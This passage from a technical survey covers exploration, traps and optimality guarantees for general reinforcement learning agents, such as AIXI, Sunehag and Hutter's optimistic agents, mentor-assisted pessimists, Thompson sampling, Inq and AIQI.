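Under the error bound, as under asymptotic optimality, an agent in a trap counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there. An agent that destroys itself at the first step and never receives any reward afterwards therefore makes only one ε-error, while an agent that learns may make hundreds. Sunehag and Hutter conclude that aiming only for the fewest errors can be a very bad idea.

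An example from Hutter's 2005 book shows that the difficulty does not depend on this way of counting. The agent has two actions. One leads to heaven, where every reward is the maximum, and the other to hell, where every reward is the minimum. In a second environment the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot find out which environment it is in before it acts, and it cannot undo its choice afterwards. For γ = 0.9, heaven is worth 10 and hell 0. If an agent that chooses for itself is deterministic, it ends up in hell in at least one of the environments. If it randomises, it ends up in hell with a probability of at least one half in at least one of them.

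Sunehag and Hutter reply that one should require rational choices as well as error bounds. They add that this does not prevent disaster, because nothing can. The requirement rules out pointless self-destruction, since an optimist won't choose an action whose best possible reward is 0 if another action might yield some reward. It does little against recklessness, since an optimist will take an action if even one hypothesis predicts very high reward from it.

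Sunehag and Hutter also suggest a more cautious agent. A pessimist first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in some environment in the class, and an optimist then chooses among the rest. The error bounds apply to the remaining actions, which may not include the best one. In the heaven-and-hell example, the pessimist rules out both actions, so the agent has to reconsider both. The pessimist also rules out every action in any class M rich enough to contain, for each action, an environment that punishes that action forever.

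### Exploration that destroys the agent

Five years later Cohen and colleagues proved that strong guarantees can be dangerous. Their theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It assumes that the agent's true environment offers no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches the value of receiving maximal reward forever. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call this restriction incapacitation, because for an advanced agent in the real world it would mean a huge loss of abilities.

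The proof uses a lemma that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a short course of action is available in some recurring situation, and the agent tries it nine times and then never again. As in Lattimore and Hutter's proof about long runs of "down", some computable environment matches the true one so far but gives maximal reward forever after the tenth attempt. The agent never makes that attempt, so it is not asymptotically optimal. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%.

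One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing something wonderful.

Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent with a finite hypothesis class does not have to try every action. For example, it jumps only if one of its hypotheses predicts more reward from jumping than any hypothesis predicts from any other action.

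Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues also consider AIXI's reluctance to explore reasonable. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of ½, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability ½ to that step never coming. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying the second action once at the very start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the second action will never give a reward has risen to 102/103. Another attempt would then lower the expected value from 0.5 to less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying.

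### Pessimists with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, present a pessimistic agent, which they say Sunehag and Hutter's optimist directly inspired. It ranks its hypotheses by current probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a share β of the total. It then follows the policy whose lowest value among these hypotheses is highest. Such an agent would hardly explore, so it can let a mentor, for instance a human, act for a step. It does this if the mentor would do sufficiently better under a randomly drawn pair of hypotheses, one about the world and one about the mentor, or if its own worst case is 0 whatever it does. In the heaven-and-hell example, with equal probabilities and β above one half, both actions have a worst case of 0, so the agent defers to the mentor.

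In the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. It also probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if the designers cannot describe the event. The proof uses an environment that is identical to the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the modified environment keeps its weight relative to the true one. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering the modified environment, and any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of 0.

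The probability of failure is at most (1−β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the modified environment. If w is 0.001, β = 0.99999 gives a 99% guarantee, but β = 0.999 gives none. Complicated environments can have much smaller weights, although a long initial period under the mentor's control would help. The result also requires the true environment to be in the class, and it depends on the mentor, who may cause the event first. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal because computing its choices is infeasible except for very simple classes.

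Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, does not assume that the true environment is in the agent's class. Its hypotheses can be partial, like Sunehag and Hutter's laws, but they do not need other laws to complete them, because the agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open. Traps remain a problem because a fully specified environment also counts as a hypothesis. The class can still contain the heaven-and-hell pair, and no policy does well in both environments. The theory's learning results therefore cover cases in which the agent can recover from its mistakes.

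Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. When the agent had no basis for assigning probabilities to the possible environments, its worst-case regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) was lower than that of classical agents. But the test problems have no states, so no action can cut off later opportunities, and the experiments do not test how the agent handles traps.

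### What it costs to ask for help

If exploration can be fatal, an agent needs another source of information, such as a mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, without further assumptions, any algorithm with access to a mentor either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless, both the rate of questions and the shortfall in the chance of avoiding catastrophe can go to zero.

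Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They object to asymptotic optimality because an agent in hell counts as successful. Their own measure compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and each reaches later states through its own actions. Entering hell therefore counts against the agent at every later step. Their algorithm brings the average loss per step to zero while asking for help less and less often, even with infinitely many states and no resets.

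The setting is narrower than Sunehag and Hutter's. The environment is a Markov decision process, and the agent must be able to judge how similar two states are, so that it can apply what the mentor did in one to the other. Learning can also be slow. The bound on total loss over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average loss per step takes about four million times as many steps.

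## Optimistic agents in stochastic environments and with growing sets of hypotheses

In a stochastic environment, a false hypothesis can give positive probability to everything the agent ever observes, so the agent can't rely on a contradiction to rule it out. AIXI avoids this problem because it only reweights such hypotheses and never discards them. Sunehag and Hutter therefore begin the stochastic case by asking when AIXI eventually acts optimally.

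### When AIXI becomes optimal

Their theorem has two conditions, dominance and optimism. The mixture ξ dominates the true environment μ if, for some constant c > 0, it gives every history at least c times the probability μ gives it. Any mixture that contains μ does this, with c equal to the weight of μ. The mixture is optimistic if, from some time on, the best value attainable in ξ is at least as high as in μ after every history the agent reaches. If ξ meets both conditions, then with probability 1 AIXI's value eventually stays within any given ε of the best attainable.

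The proof relies on David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem on the merging of opinions. Suppose an observer with belief Q watches a random sequence that follows P. If every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, the observer's forecasts for the entire future almost surely become arbitrarily close to the correct ones. Dominance guarantees that this condition holds. For example, an observer who gives equal weight to P(heads) = 0.3 and P(heads) = 0.7 will almost surely converge to correct forecasts for a coin of either kind. An observer who is certain that P(heads) = 0.69 will not converge to correct forecasts if the true value is 0.7, because a long-run share of 0.7 heads has probability zero under that belief.

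For AIXI, the sequence is the history that its own policy π\* produces. Merging therefore brings the value of π\* in ξ and its value in μ together, but the forecasts for other policies may remain wrong. This is where the proof needs optimism. For any late enough history h,

V(π\*, μ, h) ≥ V(π\*, ξ, h) − ε = max over π of V(π, ξ, h) − ε ≥ max over π of V(π, μ, h) − ε.

The first step uses merging, the second uses the definition of AIXI, and the third uses optimism. On the six-state line with equal weights, ξ dominates both environments, and its forecasts are perfect for an agent that stays at s1. But if ν1 is the true environment, the last inequality fails, because the best value at s1 is 0 in ξ and 3.12 in ν1.

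### Several priors and several Turing machines

A single mixture can be hard to make optimistic in every environment that might be true. Sunehag and Hutter therefore give the agent a finite set of mixtures and have it choose the policy and mixture that together give the highest value. Every mixture must dominate the true environment, but at any late time only one needs to be optimistic, and which one can change. In the line example, suppose the agent has the equal-weight prior and a second prior that puts a weight of 0.9 on ν1. Under the second prior, the walk has a value of about 2.2, so the agent leaves s1. It then learns from the reward at s6 which environment it is in, whichever prior it uses.

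The proof has to allow for an agent that switches between mixtures, so Sunehag and Hutter construct an artificial environment that behaves after each history like the mixture the agent is using. They show by induction that the agent's value in this environment is at least as high as the best value in any single mixture. Once all the mixtures have merged with the true environment along the agent's path, the artificial environment is also close to the true one, and the argument for AIXI applies again.

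This result matters for the best-known form of AIXI, which weights each environment according to the length of its shortest program. That length depends on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Every such machine gives a mixture that dominates all computable environments, but nobody has found a natural choice among them. Sunehag and Hutter suggest using several at once, such as machines based on the programming languages C and Haskell and on lambda calculus.

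Leike and Hutter showed how much can depend on this choice in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They take any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ, and define an environment ν that behaves like ξ while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They then mix ν and ξ with weights in the ratio 1 to ε, and the result is still universal because it contains ξ. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so their weights never change. With values scaled to a maximum of 1 and ε = 0.01, deviating is worth less than 0.01. AIXI with this mixture therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum value from doing so. If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

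Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Requiring that a machine can simulate a standard one with little extra code would not exclude it, because for ε = 0.01 the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits. They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so AIXI's Pareto optimality does not distinguish it from a bad agent. AIXI still has the property that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes to it: no agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over environments with the weights of AIXI's own prior.

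An optimistic agent with several machines is harder to mislead in this way. The dogmatic mixture never gives any policy a higher value than ξ does, so an optimistic agent with both mixtures acts as AIXI would with ξ alone. But no finite set of machines makes the agent optimistic in every computable environment. If one did, the agent would be strongly asymptotically optimal in all of them, but Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be.

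More general utility functions also lead AIXI to sets of probabilities, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that assigning utilities to events in an extended space restores ordinary expected utility.

### Discarding unlikely hypotheses

A mixture dominates each of its components, but one noisy environment usually does not dominate another, as the coins with 0.69 and 0.7 illustrate. If the agent's set consists of single environments, the predictions of a false one may therefore never merge with those of the true one, and the agent has to discard it. Sunehag and Hutter assume that the true environment belongs to a known finite class M and choose a threshold z between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent discards any environment that gives the observations so far a probability no more than z times the highest probability given by any environment. It then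 acts on the best remaining pair of policy and environment. It has to choose again at every step because bad luck can lower the value that a hypothesis predicts without refuting the hypothesis.

The agent might discard the true environment by mistake. The proof bounds this risk using the probability of the history under a false environment divided by its probability under the true one. This ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected value after the next step equals its current value. A gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With z = 0.01, each false environment therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever eliminating the true one. The true environment survives with probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1), which is 0.9 for 11 environments. If it survives, the agent eventually discards every environment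 that does not merge with it, and the agent's value then stays within any given ε of the best attainable.

With 101 environments, the same threshold guarantees nothing. A class of a million needs a z of about 10⁻⁷ to restore the probability of 0.9. With a smaller z, the agent needs more evidence to discard a false hypothesis, but the amount grows only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/z, so 10⁻⁷ requires about 3.5 times as much as 0.01. If P(heads) is 0.7, ruling out the hypothesis that it is 0.3 takes about 15 tosses at z = 0.01 and 50 at z = 10⁻⁷. If P(heads) is 0.51, ruling out a fair coin takes about 23,000 tosses at z = 0.01 and 81,000 at z = 10⁻⁷.

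### Counting errors under noise

This theorem does not limit how many errors the agent makes first, a question that Sunehag and Hutter had left open in 2012. A year later Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, answered it for a different agent, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL). Since histories never repeat, MERL tests its hypotheses by the rewards they predict:

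1. Among the policies that are optimal for some remaining environment, find the one whose value is most in dispute, meaning that the gap between the highest and lowest predictions is largest.
2. If the gap exceeds ε/4, follow this policy for d steps, where d is long enough that later rewards hardly matter. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, d is about 67.
3. Compare the actual return with the highest and lowest predictions, and add each prediction's error to a running total for the environment that made it.
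4. Discard an environment when its total is too large to be due to chance.
5. If the gap is at most ε/4, act optimally for one step according to any remaining environment.

In step 5 the choice of environment hardly matters, because all of them nearly agree on the value of every policy under consideration. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of ε-errors is at most of the order of

N / (ε²(1−γ)³) · log²( N / (δε(1−γ)) ),

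where N is the number of environments. No agent can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The constants are enormous, however. For 11 environments, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the explicit bound is more than a quadrillion steps, while the deterministic bound for a class of the same size is about 460.

Sunehag and Hutter helped to design MERL's tests, but MERL explores where its environments' predictions differ most, and their axioms forbid this kind of pure exploration. In 2015 they combined MERL's tests with an optimistic choice of action. The new agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward and compares that prediction with the lowest one for the same action. If the two differ by more than ε/4, the result counts as a test of the two environments that gave them. If they don't, and the true environment is still in the set, the action is within ε/4 of the best. Errors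 can therefore occur only during tests, and MERL's analysis limits the number of tests to the order of (M/ε²) · log²(1/δ), up to further logarithmic factors, where M is now the number of environments.

Sunehag and Hutter conjecture that the optimistic agent matches MERL's bound for every γ below 1, but they could prove it only for γ = 0, where the agent maximizes only the next reward. That case leaves out the long-term planning for which they recommend optimism. The general case is harder because the optimistic agent may change its plan at every step, whereas MERL follows one policy for d steps and can then compare the predicted return with the actual one.

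The bounds extend to some infinite classes. If every environment in the class is within ε/2 of one of a finite number of representatives, the agent can work with these representatives. For ε = 0.1, a lever that gives reward 1 with an unknown probability needs 10 representatives, but six such levers with independent probabilities need a million. Lattimore and colleagues showed that if a class has no such finite approximation, then in general no finite bound exists.

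### Adding hypotheses over time

An agent that knows only that the true environment is on an infinite list cannot compare all the hypotheses at once, so Sunehag and Hutter let it start with a few and add more. The agent counts the time steps at which its current hypotheses disagree by more than ε about the value of its chosen policy. Whenever this count is below a threshold N(t), which grows without limit, the agent adds the next environment on the list. Frequent disagreement therefore delays new hypotheses until the agent has dealt with the ones it has.

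In the deterministic case, Sunehag and Hutter set ε to zero and state the result for γ = 0. Every disagreement then leads to a contradiction, so the number of errors is at most the number of disagreements plus the time until the true environment enters the hypothesis set. If the agent admits at most N(t) environments by time t, the number of disagreements stays below N(t). When N(t)/t goes to zero, the share of errors does too, and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal.

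A budget that grows more slowly makes later errors rarer, but the true environment may enter the class later. With N(t) = √t, the agent has fewer than 1,000 disagreements in its first million steps, but the 500th environment can't enter until about step 250,000. If the budget grows like the base-2 logarithm of t, that environment can't enter until about step 2⁵⁰⁰. The agent can't stop adding hypotheses once it has the right one, because it can't tell when it does.

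For stochastic environments, Sunehag and Hutter again assume that every environment on the list dominates the true one, and they require at least one to be optimistic after any given history. Every environment then eventually enters the set, and the number of errors exceeds the number of disagreements by at most a constant. But a new environment may take arbitrarily long to merge with the others, so no choice of budget is known to make the share of errors go to zero. Sunehag and Hutter suggest discarding an environment after a fixed number of substantial disagreements and lowering ε as the set grows, but leave the problem open.

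### Agents that explore without optimism

Other agents do have guarantees for infinite stochastic classes. All the guarantees in this table assume that the agent's class contains the truth:

| Agent | Environments | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist with threshold z | Finite stochastic class | Gap to the best value goes to zero, with probability at least 1 − z(\|M\| − 1) |
| Optimist with a budget | Countable deterministic class | Average gap goes to zero |
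| BayesExp | All computable stochastic environments, if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age | Average gap goes to zero |
| Thompson sampling | Any countable stochastic class | Expected gap goes to zero |
| Inq | All computable stochastic environments, if the horizon is bounded | Gap goes to zero with probability 1 |

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his doctoral thesis, is a Bayesian agent with added exploration phases, in which it ignores reward and maximises the information it expects to gain. Leike and Hutter object that the agent has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Sunehag and Hutter propose replacing these phases with optimism and conjecture that the resulting agent would have a nearly optimal error bound.

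Thompson sampling lets reward guide exploration. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment until any later rewards are discounted to almost nothing, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero. If the agent can also always recover from its mistakes, and its discounting meets some mild conditions, its average loss per step compared with the best policy goes to zero.

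The agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it commits to each plan. In a counterexample from the same paper, it can earn ½ per step or try a path that might have opened since its last visit. It tries the path infinitely often. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it follows the plan and continues, which for γ = 0.9 lowers its value by at least 0.045 on a scale where the maximum is 1. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues later wrote that it is.

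Another of their examples shows a drawback of Thompson sampling that optimism shares. One lever is known to give a reward of 0.99, and one of 100 others gives 1 while the rest give 0. For γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent with equal weights always chooses the known lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one, and then needs about 5,000 steps to make up the lost reward. An optimist would do the same, since each remaining hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 from a different lever.

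Inq avoids the problem with commitment by deciding at every step whether to continue exploring. It considers expeditions of every length m and takes the next step of each with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m+1)). The total information it expects to gain is finite, so the probability that it explores tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem does not apply to Inq because Inq chooses its actions partly at random.

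The guarantee does not cover speed. The agent follows a ten-step expedition with probability at most 1/1,100 at each step, so its chance of completing the expedition from a given starting point is below 1 in 10³⁰ unless other plans prescribe the same actions. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version in simulated grids, where the agent had to find a single source of reward. The agent performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid, and on a 20 × 20 grid it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling moved at random when it drew an environment whose reward lay beyond its six-step planning horizon.

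All these agents model their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents the first agent to have a comparable guarantee without modeling its environment. The agent, AIQI, predicts the return that will follow each action under its own policy. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. With probability 1, its gap eventually stays below a chosen ε. For γ = 0.9 and an ε of 10% of the maximum value, the proof allows at most one random choice per 1,000 steps on average. Because the rate of random choices never falls, the gap need not go to zero.

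AIQI's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its own future returns, which depends on how AIQI itself will act. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that lets an agent reason about policies like its own. Sunehag and Hutter's optimist with MERL's tests is also essentially model-free, because it uses each environment only as a source of recommended actions and predicted returns. Unlike AIQI, though, the optimist never acts at random. Some of AIQI's random actions would be irrational by Sunehag and Hutter's axioms, because AIQI may take an action even when another action is better under every hypothesis.
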